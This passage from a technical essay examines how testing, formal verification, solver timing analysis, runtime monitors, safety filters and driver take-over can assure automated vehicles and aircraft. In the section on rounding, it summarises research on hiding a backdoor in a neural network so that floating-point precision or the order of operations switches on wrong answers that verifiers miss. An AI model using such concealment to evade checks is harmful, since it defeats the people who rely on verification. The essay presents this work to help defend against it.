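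However, a team can comply with every applicable standard without being prompted by any of them to ask how its solver behaves. A good hazard analysis would raise the question, but only if someone on the team knows how solvers fail. For learned models, the AI standards list the typical causes of failure, evidently to avoid relying on a team happening to know them. Solvers also have typical causes of failure, which could be listed on a single page.

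The second argument seems to support guidance more than a new standard. A short annex to ISO 21448 or TS 22440 would meet most of the need, and it could apply whether or not solvers legally count as AI. It could recommend that developers state which solver statuses the calling program accepts, what the system does when no solution exists, how large a constraint violation the tolerances permit in metres or milligrams, and what evidence shows that the solver finishes in time in the hardest situations. The annex could exempt calculations with a fixed number of steps and apply only to searches that can end without an answer, so that it doesn't cover harmless programs.

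## What can testing and proof establish?

Developers who want to show that a solver finishes in time, or that a detector rarely misses a pedestrian, can test the component or try to prove something about it. Testing covers only the inputs they try, while a proof can cover every input in a stated range, but only for a property they can define mathematically.

### How many hours of testing?

If a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of $n$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This chance falls to 5 percent when $\lambda n$ is about 3, so after $n$ failure-free hours engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that

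$$\lambda \le \frac{3}{n}.$$

A claim of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour requires 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that testing cannot establish such rates for any software, including conventional programs. They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, and found that these still require an excessive amount of testing.

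Large fleets make weaker claims testable. Waymo's cars cover two million miles a week, which is 100,000 hours if they average 20 miles per hour. At that pace, 3 billion hours would take about 575 years. Showing that the cars meet the European limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour would take 30 million hours without a death, or just under six years. One death would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, or nine years. But a company that updates its software every few weeks never accumulates six years on one version, so it has to argue that the hours on older versions still count.

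The formula also assumes that the test hours resemble the hours in service. Suppose a car completes 3 million test hours without a failure, which seems to show a failure rate below $10^{-6}$ per hour. If heavy rain makes up 0.1 percent of the test but 1 percent of service, the car has only 3,000 test hours in rain, and its failure rate in rain could be as high as $10^{-3}$. Rain alone could contribute $0.01 \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-5}$ failures per hour in service, ten times the limit the test seemed to establish. Testers must also notice every failure, which is difficult when a solver wrongly reports "infeasible", because the error may leave no trace.

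### What simulation and prior evidence add

Simulation saves time by skipping the uneventful hours. If a dangerous encounter happens once in 1,000 hours, a car that fails in at most one in a million of these encounters meets the $10^{-9}$ target. Testing this takes 3 million simulated encounters. If each takes 20 seconds, 1,000 computers could run them all in about 17 hours.

The result depends on how closely the simulator matches real encounters. Suppose one real encounter in 100,000 involves something the simulator lacks, such as a truck with tree trunks sticking out of the back, and the car always fails when it meets one. The true failure rate is at least ten times the target, even though the car passed every simulated encounter. Simulation is more convincing for the planner than for the detector, because the planner's input is a list of positions and speeds, which is much easier to imitate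 than a camera image, although the simulated positions still need realistic errors.

Engineers can also combine a test with what they knew beforehand. Suppose a review of a short conventional program leaves them 90 percent sure that it has no dangerous fault, and they think any fault would cause a failure about once in 10,000 hours. After 30,000 failure-free hours, the probability of a fault falls from 10 percent to

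$$\frac{0.1 \times e^{-3}}{0.9 + 0.1 \times e^{-3}} \approx 0.6\%.$$

If the fault would instead cause a failure once in 10 million hours, the same test leaves the probability at almost 10 percent. Testing can rule out frequent failures, but the case against rare ones depends on the earlier evidence. This reasoning is useful for a program that might be free of faults, but much less so for a pedestrian detector, whose developers already know that it misses people.

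### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that its output meets some condition for every input in a given region $D$. Verifiers usually rewrite the condition so that they have to prove

$$f(x) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } x \in D.$$

For example, take a tiny network that warns a pilot about an approaching aircraft. Its input $x$ is how far to the right the other aircraft will pass, in kilometres, with negative numbers for the left. The network has two units, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$, and warns the pilot if

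$$y = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2$$

is at least zero. The property to prove is that it warns for every $x$ between −1 and 1.

A simple verifier starts by bounding each unit separately. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at least $1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$. This bound is too low to prove the property because it allows both units to be positive at once, which can't happen. The verifier then splits the region at zero. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is at least 0.5. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ is also at least 0.5. This proves the property for all of the infinitely many values of $x$ in the region. If the region extended to 2 kilometres, the verifier could find a counterexample such as $x = 1.8$, where $y$ is −0.3.

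This is the branch-and-bound method of integer programming applied to a network, and it has the same weakness because each additional unit can double the number of cases.

### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, suits this kind of proof unusually well. Its precomputed table of scores takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that networks trained to approximate the table performed as well as the original in simulation. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the resulting 45 networks take up about 3 megabytes. They choose among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

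Each network has only five inputs, which describe the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. An engineer can therefore express a property, such as "if the other aircraft is close and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn", as a range for each input and a condition on the scores.

Proving many such properties does not prove that the aircraft will avoid each other. A collision depends on a series of advisories, on how both aircraft move between advisories, and on switches from one network to another. In 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted that nobody had proved that no starting position could lead to a collision. The properties also have to be the right ones, because a network can match the table perfectly and still give bad advice if the table's model of how aircraft move is wrong.

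*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes shrinking the table by storing it as a graph of yes-or-no decisions instead of a neural network, and presents a way to verify the graph.

### How large a network?

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. In 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the following year's test problems, which include these:

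| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Regular |
| Generator of road images, joined to a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Regular |
| Classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Regular |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Extended |
| VGGNet-16, a classifier of ordinary photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | Extended |

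A problem entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. The table therefore shows which networks the field was ready to attempt, and a network's inclusion does not mean that a tool proved its properties. On this evidence, the field routinely attempts image classifiers with a few million parameters, and those with more than 100 million are at the limit of what it attempts.

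The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Halving the range of every input gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu's five inputs, but $2^{3072}$ for a small photograph. The property matters too, since some properties checked for VGGNet-16 allow only a single pixel to change. Architecture also matters. The competition's two vision transformers have fewer parameters than many simpler networks, but their designers still had to reduce the number of layers to make verification feasible. Both networks classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

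The competition also includes networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters that imitate an optimiser for power grids. The properties to be verified come from the optimiser's constraints. The verifier has to show that, for every demand near a given level, the network's answer violates limits such as line capacity by no more than a set amount. When a network replaces a solver, the solver's constraints can therefore provide a usable specification, but a pedestrian detector has no solver to provide one.

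### Why "recognises pedestrians" is not yet a property

Engineers can't prove that a detector recognises pedestrians, because they would have to define the region $D$ of all images that contain one, and nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Verifiers therefore prove something much narrower, called local robustness. They take one image $x^*$ that a person has labelled and consider every image close to it:

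$$D = \{x : \lVert x - x^*\rVert \le \epsilon\}.$$

The property is that the network gives all of these images the same label. In the competition's problems for vision transformers, each pixel value may change by at most 1/255, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. With 3,072 values that can each go down, stay the same or go up, there are up to $3^{3072}$ such images, far more than anyone could test. They all look the same to a person, and they don't include images of the same pedestrian one pace to the left, in a darker coat or in the rain.

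One way around this is to have a second network generate the images. In the road-image problem in the table, a generator produces a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another network estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance for every scene in a range of settings. This is much closer to what a carmaker wants to know. However, the proof covers only scenes that the generator can produce, and each scene is determined by just five numbers, one for the distance and four for everything else. The proof gives no assurance about fog, for example, if the generator never produces a vehicle in fog.

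### When rounding defeats the verifier

Most verifiers assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, the next representable number after $2^{24}$ is $2^{24} + 2$, so computing $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0, whereas double precision gives the correct answer, 1.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this difference to hide malicious behaviour from verifiers. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a unit that computes a sum like this one. Depending on the result, the network works normally or gives wrong answers. Its accuracy was 98.11 percent at one precision and 0.11 percent at the other.

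The behaviour of other versions depended on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and software. On the same graphics processor, one network was 0.11 percent accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 percent accurate when it processed them in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the altered networks. All ten configurations missed the version that reacted to precision. Of the three versions that reacted to order, all ten found the easiest, four found the middle one, which the researchers attribute to luck, and none found the hardest. None of the computing environments they tried triggered the bad behaviour in that hardest version, so they observed it in practice only in the other versions.

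An earlier attack, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), constructed images that made networks fail despite a verifier's guarantee. Zombori and colleagues (2021) instead exploited rounding errors inside the optimisation solvers that some verifiers use. When Szász and colleagues repeated the 2021 attack, it succeeded against three of the eight configurations for which they had results, all of which rely on some form of optimisation.

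These are deliberate attacks, and an honestly trained network is less exposed. Rounding normally changes its outputs very little, so engineers can ask for a proof that $f(x)$ is at least a small positive margin, rather than at least zero. They still have to show that the margin exceeds the rounding error on the real hardware. A stronger remedy is to fix the precision and order of every operation on the vehicle's computer and have the verifier follow the same steps. This is easier for networks that use only whole numbers or fixed-point arithmetic.

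Rounding even makes the competition hard to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated a constraint by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another gave a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the original problem exactly to show that another tool is wrong.

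### A bound on a solver's running time

For some solvers, engineers can calculate the longest possible running time instead of searching for it through trial runs. *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (Arnström, Broman and Axehill, 2023) does this for controllers with a linear model, linear constraints and a quadratic objective.

Their method applies to active-set solvers, which repeatedly guess which constraints the best plan will meet exactly. In each round, the solver solves a set of linear equations based on its current guess, then adds or removes one constraint. The controller's measurements can take infinitely many values, but they lead to only a finite number of sequences of guesses. The processor carries out the same instructions for any two problems with the same sequence, so they take equally long. The method divides all possible measurements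 into regions that share a sequence. Engineers then run one problem from each region on the real processor and record the longest time.

The researchers tried this on a controller that balances a pendulum on a moving cart:

| Steps planned ahead | Regions | Time to run the selected problems | Longest run, in processor cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,003 | 6 seconds | 48,543 |
| 10 | 89,149 | 6 minutes | 136,809 |
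| 14 | 1,543,888 | 2.5 hours | 322,566 |

They did not need to run every region, because some sequences are the beginning of a longer one. To check the ten-step result, they ran a million random problems, and each took exactly as many cycles as predicted. A commercial tool that analyses program code without running it gave a bound of 5.7 million cycles, about 40 times too high. Ordinary testing would also be unreliable, because the controller's problem depends on eight numbers and 89,149 evenly spaced tests would try only about four values of each.

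The method works only if the solver starts from the same processor state every time, nothing interrupts it, and its code takes no shortcuts that depend on the measurements. The number of regions also grows quickly with the length of the plan. A car's planner would not qualify as it stands, because keeping two metres from a pedestrian is not a linear constraint.

Even where the method applies, it guarantees only that the solver stops in time. The solver may stop without a plan because none exists, and if the linear model describes the pendulum badly, the controller will issue a wrong command within the deadline.

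### Machine-checked proofs of solver code

A proof about the code itself can show that the solver returns a good plan whenever the problem meets certain conditions. In *Credible Autocoding of Convex Optimization Algorithms*, Wang, Jobredeaux and colleagues (2014) took an early step by writing the mathematical argument for an interior-point solver into its code as comments. They used real numbers in the comments instead of the computer's rounded ones, and left automatic checking of the proof to later work.

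In *Experiments in Verification of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2018), Davy, Feron and colleagues present what they describe as the first code-level proof of an interior-point method. Their generator writes a solver in C for one linear problem, along with statements of what each part of the code should achieve. Other software turns these statements into up to thousands of small logical steps, depending on the problem, and an SMT solver checks them. The central argument is that in every round of the main loop, the current plan still satisfies the constraints and stays close to the path that leads to the optimum, and the solver makes at least a fixed amount of progress. The number of rounds needed is therefore known before the program runs.

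The researchers tested only tiny problems, about 100 random ones of each size, with two to four variables. The proof for three variables and nine constraints took about two minutes. By comparison, a planner that chooses braking and steering for the next two seconds, in steps of 100 milliseconds, has 40 variables. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the routine for solving linear equations is correct and that some theorems about optimisation hold, and it ignores rounding. It depends on an SMT solver, a kind of program in which researchers keep finding bugs.

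Cohen, Feron and Garoche (2020), in *Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control*, dealt with rounding by choosing a slower but simpler algorithm, the ellipsoid method. It begins with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) large enough to contain the best plan. Each round cuts the ellipsoid in half through its centre, discards the half that cannot contain the best plan, and encloses the other half in a new, smaller ellipsoid. With $n$ variables, the method comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value after at most

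$$N = 2n(n+1)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{R\,V}{r\,\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds. Here $R$ is the radius of a ball that contains all the permitted plans, $r$ is the radius of a ball that fits inside them, and $V$ is the largest possible difference in the objective between two plans.

They applied this to landing a small laboratory helicopter in simulation. With $n = 16$, $R = 322$, $r = 8.06$, $V = 162$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the formula gives a bound of 5,528 rounds. The bound holds for every starting state within a stated range, so it covers every problem the controller solves during a landing. To allow for rounding, they enlarged each ellipsoid by about 0.07 percent, which guarantees that the best plan stays inside. The ellipsoids then shrink more slowly, so the bound rises to 6,817 rounds. The calculation leaves out some extremely small terms, so it is not quite a full proof.

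Computing one solution took about 0.2 seconds on a desktop processor. That is fast enough for the helicopter's controller, which acts every half second, but too slow for a car that replans ten times a second.

Cohen and colleagues verify one requirement, that the solver returns a permitted and nearly optimal plan within the stated number of rounds. They do not examine requirements on the helicopter's control. Their proof covers a linear approximation of the rule for staying above the ground, not the true rule. The approximation is for small angles, but the landing begins at an elevation of 25 degrees.

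### Certificates and exact solving

Proving a large solver correct is currently out of reach, but another program can check each answer. In the earlier example of a city that needs 100 MW, the distant station's output $a$ costs 20 dollars per MWh, the local station's output $b$ costs 50, and the line from the distant station carries at most 60 MW. The solver's plan of 60 MW and 40 MW costs 3,200 dollars an hour. A certificate that nothing cheaper exists fits on one line:

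$$20a + 50b = 50(a+b) - 30a \;\ge\; 50\times100 - 30\times60 = 3{,}200.$$

Checking this takes a little arithmetic, no matter how the solver found its plan. Problems with whole-number variables need two more kinds of step. One is rounding, which turns $2x \le 7$ into $x \le 3$ when $x$ must be a whole number. The other is splitting the problem into cases, such as a power station being on or off, and proving the claim in each.

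*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes the exact mode added in version 10 of SCIP, the open-source solver whose rounding errors sometimes made it reject correct solutions. This mode solves linear problems with whole-number variables without any tolerances. To save time, it still does much of the work in ordinary arithmetic, rounding every result in the safe direction, and uses exact fractions when that isn't enough. It can also write a certificate made up of the three kinds of step above. Two separate programs can check the certificate, and one of them has a machine-checked proof of its own correctness.

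The exact mode is slower than the default mode. On a standard set of problems, with two hours for each run, the exact mode solved 161 runs and the default mode solved 342. On the runs that every tested version solved, the exact mode took 6.8 times as long on average. Part of the slowdown comes from features that don't yet work in exact mode. With those features switched off, the default mode was only 3.6 times as fast. Writing and checking the certificate adds time, but no more than solving the problem took.

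A grid operator scheduling power stations for the next day might accept that delay, but it would be too long for a car's planner. The certificate is also incomplete for most problems, because SCIP simplifies the problem before the main search and the certificate covers only the simplified version. Hojny and colleagues note that a separate check confirms that the final plan satisfies the original constraints. A mistake in simplification could therefore make SCIP miss a better plan, but the check would catch any plan that violated those constraints.

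Exact arithmetic does not make the model right. Without the 60 MW limit, the solver can just as well certify the plan that overloads the line, which costs 2,000 dollars an hour:

$$20a + 50b = 20(a+b) + 30b \;\ge\; 20\times100 = 2{,}000.$$

Every step of that certificate is correct.

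## Can a monitor or a fallback contain the hazard?

Tests and proofs done before a system enters service leave gaps, so engineers also add protections that work while it runs. A run-time monitor checks a complex component and can override it, and a fallback is what the system does when that happens. If the monitor and fallback are both simple enough to develop to a high integrity level, the learned model or solver they guard can be developed to a lower one.

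### The Simplex architecture

The classic design of this kind is Simplex, which dates from the 1990s. It has a primary controller, which performs well but which nobody has fully verified, and a backup controller, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes as certified in advance to keep the system within a safe region. A decision module chooses between them. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the logic, which runs in every control cycle:

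1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the system would reach under that command by the next cycle.
3. It checks whether the backup controller could keep the system safe from that state onwards.
4. If so, the command goes ahead. If not, the backup controller takes over immediately.

The backup will work when it takes over, because the check in the previous cycle confirmed it could. This argument requires a safe starting state and an accurate model of how the system moves, but it does not depend on how the primary controller behaves.

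A monitor that checks only whether the next state is acceptable in itself would switch to the backup too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but can no longer avoid a crash. A car at 50 km/h whose backup is to brake at 7 m/s² needs 13.8 metres to brake to a stop. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to build up force, that adds 4.2 metres, and waiting one more cycle before switching adds another 1.4. The monitor must therefore switch while the obstacle is still about 19 metres away. At 17 metres, the backup can no longer prevent a collision.

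Engineers can compute the set of safe states in advance or simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle. A precomputed set is quick to check but usually leaves out some safe states, so the backup takes over more often than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, precomputed sets for several backup controllers and different conditions, then selected among them in operation. They tested this method on a real mobile robot with a learned controller. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The worst case was under a tenth of the control period but almost 150 times the average, so a time allowance based on the average would have been far too short.

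The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters applies the same logic with a human pilot as the primary controller. It continually predicts where one fixed manoeuvre, rolling level and pulling up, would take the aircraft. When that path comes too close to the mapped terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

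AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots after its introduction in 2014. Air Combat Command reports that earlier tests produced 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the failure rate is below about one in 560 recoveries, with 95 percent confidence. That is excellent for a pilot who would otherwise hit the ground, but it would not be enough for a monitor that had to step in every hour.

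ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during design. The protective components must still meet the assurance level that the aircraft's safety assessment requires.

### Monitors for learned components

The simplest monitor checks outputs against limits, for example by rejecting a pedestrian detection that moves 20 metres between two frames. An empty list of pedestrians usually falls within such limits.

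Checking against a second sensor can reveal some of these misses. Suppose a car's camera misses 3 percent of pedestrians, its radar misses 10 percent, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports someone, it misses only 0.3 percent of pedestrians, but it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. If it brakes only when both report someone, it has far fewer false alarms but misses 12.7 percent of pedestrians. If the sensors tend to miss the same pedestrians, braking on either report will miss more than 0.3 percent.

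A third kind of monitor detects unfamiliar input without needing to know the right answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that such detectors can also look for gradual shifts across many inputs, which may prompt developers to retrain the model and revise the safety case.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the intended approach. Another rejected images with extreme values of properties such as brightness. The last compared the network's internal values with those it had produced for correct detections. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 synthetic images, by a strict standard for how closely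 its box had to match the runway. The results imply these rates:

| Monitor | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 77% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 80% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 80% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 52% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected 41 percent of the images and caught 48 percent of the errors. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught 41 percent. Some of the rejected images lay outside the intended approach, where the system should not operate anyway, but Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

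Other tests used artificially corrupted images. With light noise, the image-property monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected almost every image. With medium frosted blur, the network's error rate nearly doubled to 38.6 percent, and the monitor caught fewer than one error in six.

A monitor can do better if it learns to predict the mistakes of a particular detector. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained such a monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, using images in which a detector had or had not missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. On ordinary photographs, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3 percent in all images. Three standard methods for flagging unfamiliar input could barely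 distinguish the images with missed people from the others (AUROC of 52 to 54 percent, where guessing scores 50), because a detector also misses people in familiar-looking scenes.

The benefit was much smaller on unfamiliar images. Across six styles, including sketches, cartoons and bad weather, the average share of people found rose only from 29.1 to 34.2 percent. In bad weather, the most relevant style for a car, the share rose from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for new kinds of image as well, which contradicts its results.

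Even a 5 percent false-alarm rate is high for a car, because at ten images a second it means 1,800 false alarms an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about 4.5 an hour if the alarms were independent, but false alarms tend to repeat from one image to the next, as misses do. A car could respond to such alarms by slowing down a little, but not by braking hard each time.

### Fallbacks for solvers

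When a checking program rejects a solver's plan, or the solver returns no plan, the car needs a fallback within a fraction of a second.

One fallback is to continue with the last valid plan. If that plan covered three seconds and ended with the car at rest, the remaining 2.9 seconds should still satisfy the constraints in the next cycle. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses this reasoning to prove that the next problem will also have a solution. If a mobile robot's problem becomes infeasible anyway, the guide recommends stopping the robot and checking the log. This is sensible because infeasibility means one of the proof's assumptions was wrong.

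An old plan is also valid only for a limited time, so *Riemannian Real-Time Optimization for Robotics* (2026) sets a validity period for each stored plan and requires the backup solver to finish within it. For a car, an old plan can become unsafe sooner. If the solver ran out of time because a pedestrian stepped out, the previous plan does not account for that pedestrian, so the car must check the plan against the latest detections before using it.

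Designers can also decide in advance which constraints to give up first. If no plan satisfies them all, the planner might drop the lane boundary, then the two-metre distance, but never the requirement to avoid hitting someone. Unlike a penalty that is too low, a fixed order never sacrifices clearance for a smoother ride. However, each attempt means solving another problem, and if that takes 40 milliseconds, the planner has time for only two attempts in a 100-millisecond cycle. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) starts with relaxed constraints and tightens them gradually. If time runs out, the vehicle uses the latest partly relaxed plan only if it passes a separate check.

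The most predictable fallback is a fixed control law, a formula that computes a command from the current state without search. *Autonomous Navigation with Convergence Guarantees in Complex Dynamic Environments* (2023) uses one when the robot's planner has no solution. *Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems* (2024) uses a fixed law to correct deviations from a stored plan. Under the paper's assumptions, the system satisfies its constraints even if the solver never succeeds again, though it performs less well.

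### Safety filters

A Simplex system replaces one controller's command with another's. A safety filter instead solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle to change the proposed command as little as possible, so the filter is itself a solver-based component.

Many filters use a control barrier function $h$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall, and the limit tightens as $h$ approaches zero. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applies this method to cruise control and lane keeping.

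Take a car at speed $v$, with a person standing $z$ metres ahead, and let $h = z - 2$. The rule limits the car's speed to $ph$, where the designers choose $p$. The filter controls acceleration $a$ rather than speed, so it applies the same rule again to the margin below that limit, $ph - v$. This gives

$$\text{minimise } (a - a_{\text{plan}})^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad a \le p^2(z-2) - 2pv,\quad a \ge -a_{\max}.$$

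The last constraint is the strongest braking the car can manage, say 8 m/s² on a dry road and 5 on a wet one. With $p = 0.5$ per second and a speed of 50 km/h, the result depends on where the person appears:

| Distance | Braking required | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | None | Feasible | Feasible |
| 30 m | 6.9 m/s² | Feasible | Infeasible, though full braking would stop the car 10.7 m short |
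| 17 m | 10.1 m/s² | Infeasible, though full braking would stop the car 4.9 m short | Infeasible, though full braking would cut the impact speed to 17 km/h |

The stopping distances ignore the time the brakes take to build up force. The optimisation problem has no solution just when the car most needs to brake. If the program then passes on the planner's original command, the car may not brake at all. The simple remedy here is for the car to brake as hard as it can when the filter reports "infeasible".

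*Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) describes this conflict for cruise control, and *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) points out that a value of $p$ that works on a sunny day may fail in rain. In a simulation where the car in front slowed down, *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) found that a filter with fixed parameters became infeasible partway through, while one that adjusted them did not.

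Another repair is to build the stopping distance into the barrier function, as $h = z - 2 - v^2/(2a_{\max})$. As long as $h$ is at least zero, the filter never requires more braking than $a_{\max}$, but $a_{\max}$ must be right for the road surface. No barrier function can maintain the two-metre gap if the person first appears too close for full braking to maintain it.

Researchers disagree about whether filters make control smoother. Hobbs and colleagues say filters eliminate chatter, the rapid alternation between commands that abrupt switching can cause. Jäger and colleagues list chatter among the filters' main drawbacks, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region can turn a constraint on and off repeatedly. Filters probably help when measurements are precise, but help less when the measurements are noisy.

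### Handing over to a person

A car can also alert its driver to take over. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the average take-over times from 129 studies. Drivers tended to respond faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a take-over in the experiment. Those with a handheld device or a visual task were slower. Studies with longer average times also had more variation between drivers.

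The human-factors website Visual Expert puts take-over times at up to four seconds or more, and cites a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton which found that drivers need more than seven seconds once differences between them are taken into account. At 50 km/h, a car travels 56 metres in four seconds and 97 metres in seven. A driver who isn't already watching the road therefore can't be the fallback when a pedestrian steps out 19 metres ahead. Handing over is more realistic when the car can predict well in advance that it will leave its operational design domain, for example at a motorway exit.

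Even these times may be optimistic. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that participants knew they were in an experiment, that individuals could be much slower than the averages, and that collisions are the outliers. The analysis covered how quickly drivers took over, but not how well they then drove. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* argues that reaction time is not enough to judge this, because drivers need further time to stabilise the car. A car that relies on its driver still needs its own fallback in case the driver doesn't respond, as happened with the operator in Tempe.

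### Can the monitor carry the whole burden?

Hobbs and colleagues say that properly assured run-time protection guarantees the safety of the whole system, whatever the primary controller does. That would make it unnecessary to verify the learned model or the solver, but they also say that this protection should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

The guarantee assumes that the monitor's input matches the true state of the world. If a car's planner and monitor both get their list of pedestrians from the same detector, the planner won't avoid a person the detector misses, and the monitor won't check the car's distance from them. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) proves that a system can satisfy its constraints before and after a perception failure by always keeping a fallback plan ready. However, the proof requires perception errors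 to stay within a known bound until another monitor reports the failure, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who goes undetected for a second without an alarm.

Bad input can also make the protection dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues note that with a faulty navigation system, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Other checks therefore disable Auto GCAS when a system it depends on fails, which leaves the pilot unprotected.

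Sometimes no safe state is within reach. A car can usually stop, but stopping on a level crossing is dangerous. Pulling over can be dangerous too: a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian because it responded to a collision by pulling over. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to be something like circling at a safe height, which works only while it has fuel.

Frequent false alarms can create hazards, such as hard braking with a truck close behind. They also lead people to disable the protection. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery by Auto GCAS would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". They also asked pilots in test flights when they would want an aggressive recovery to begin, and concluded that the system should wait until less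 than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to recover. Waiting reduces false alarms but leaves less room for error. Uber made a similar trade-off in Tempe when it suppressed emergency braking for a second.

The best reply to these objections is that a monitor only has to check a narrow property. Auto GCAS checks only whether one manoeuvre would still clear the ground. The terrain hardly changes, and the aircraft's instruments measure its position whether or not the pilot is conscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying into terrain accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, so this one property matters a great deal.

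Other functions also have a narrow property that a simple program can check. A drone can turn back before it crosses a boundary, and a robot arm can slow down when a light curtain detects someone nearby. A lift door can reopen when anything blocks it, and a false alarm delays the lift by only a few seconds. A grid operator can check a solver's schedule against the capacity of every line before using it. An insulin pump can cap the dose it delivers in an hour, although a cap high enough for a meal may still be too high for a patient whose glucose is already low.

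A monitor for a pedestrian detector can check the narrow property that nothing solid is in the car's path. A monitor for a system that diagnoses eye disease from a photograph can reject a blurred image, but it can check whether a clear image shows disease only by making the diagnosis again.
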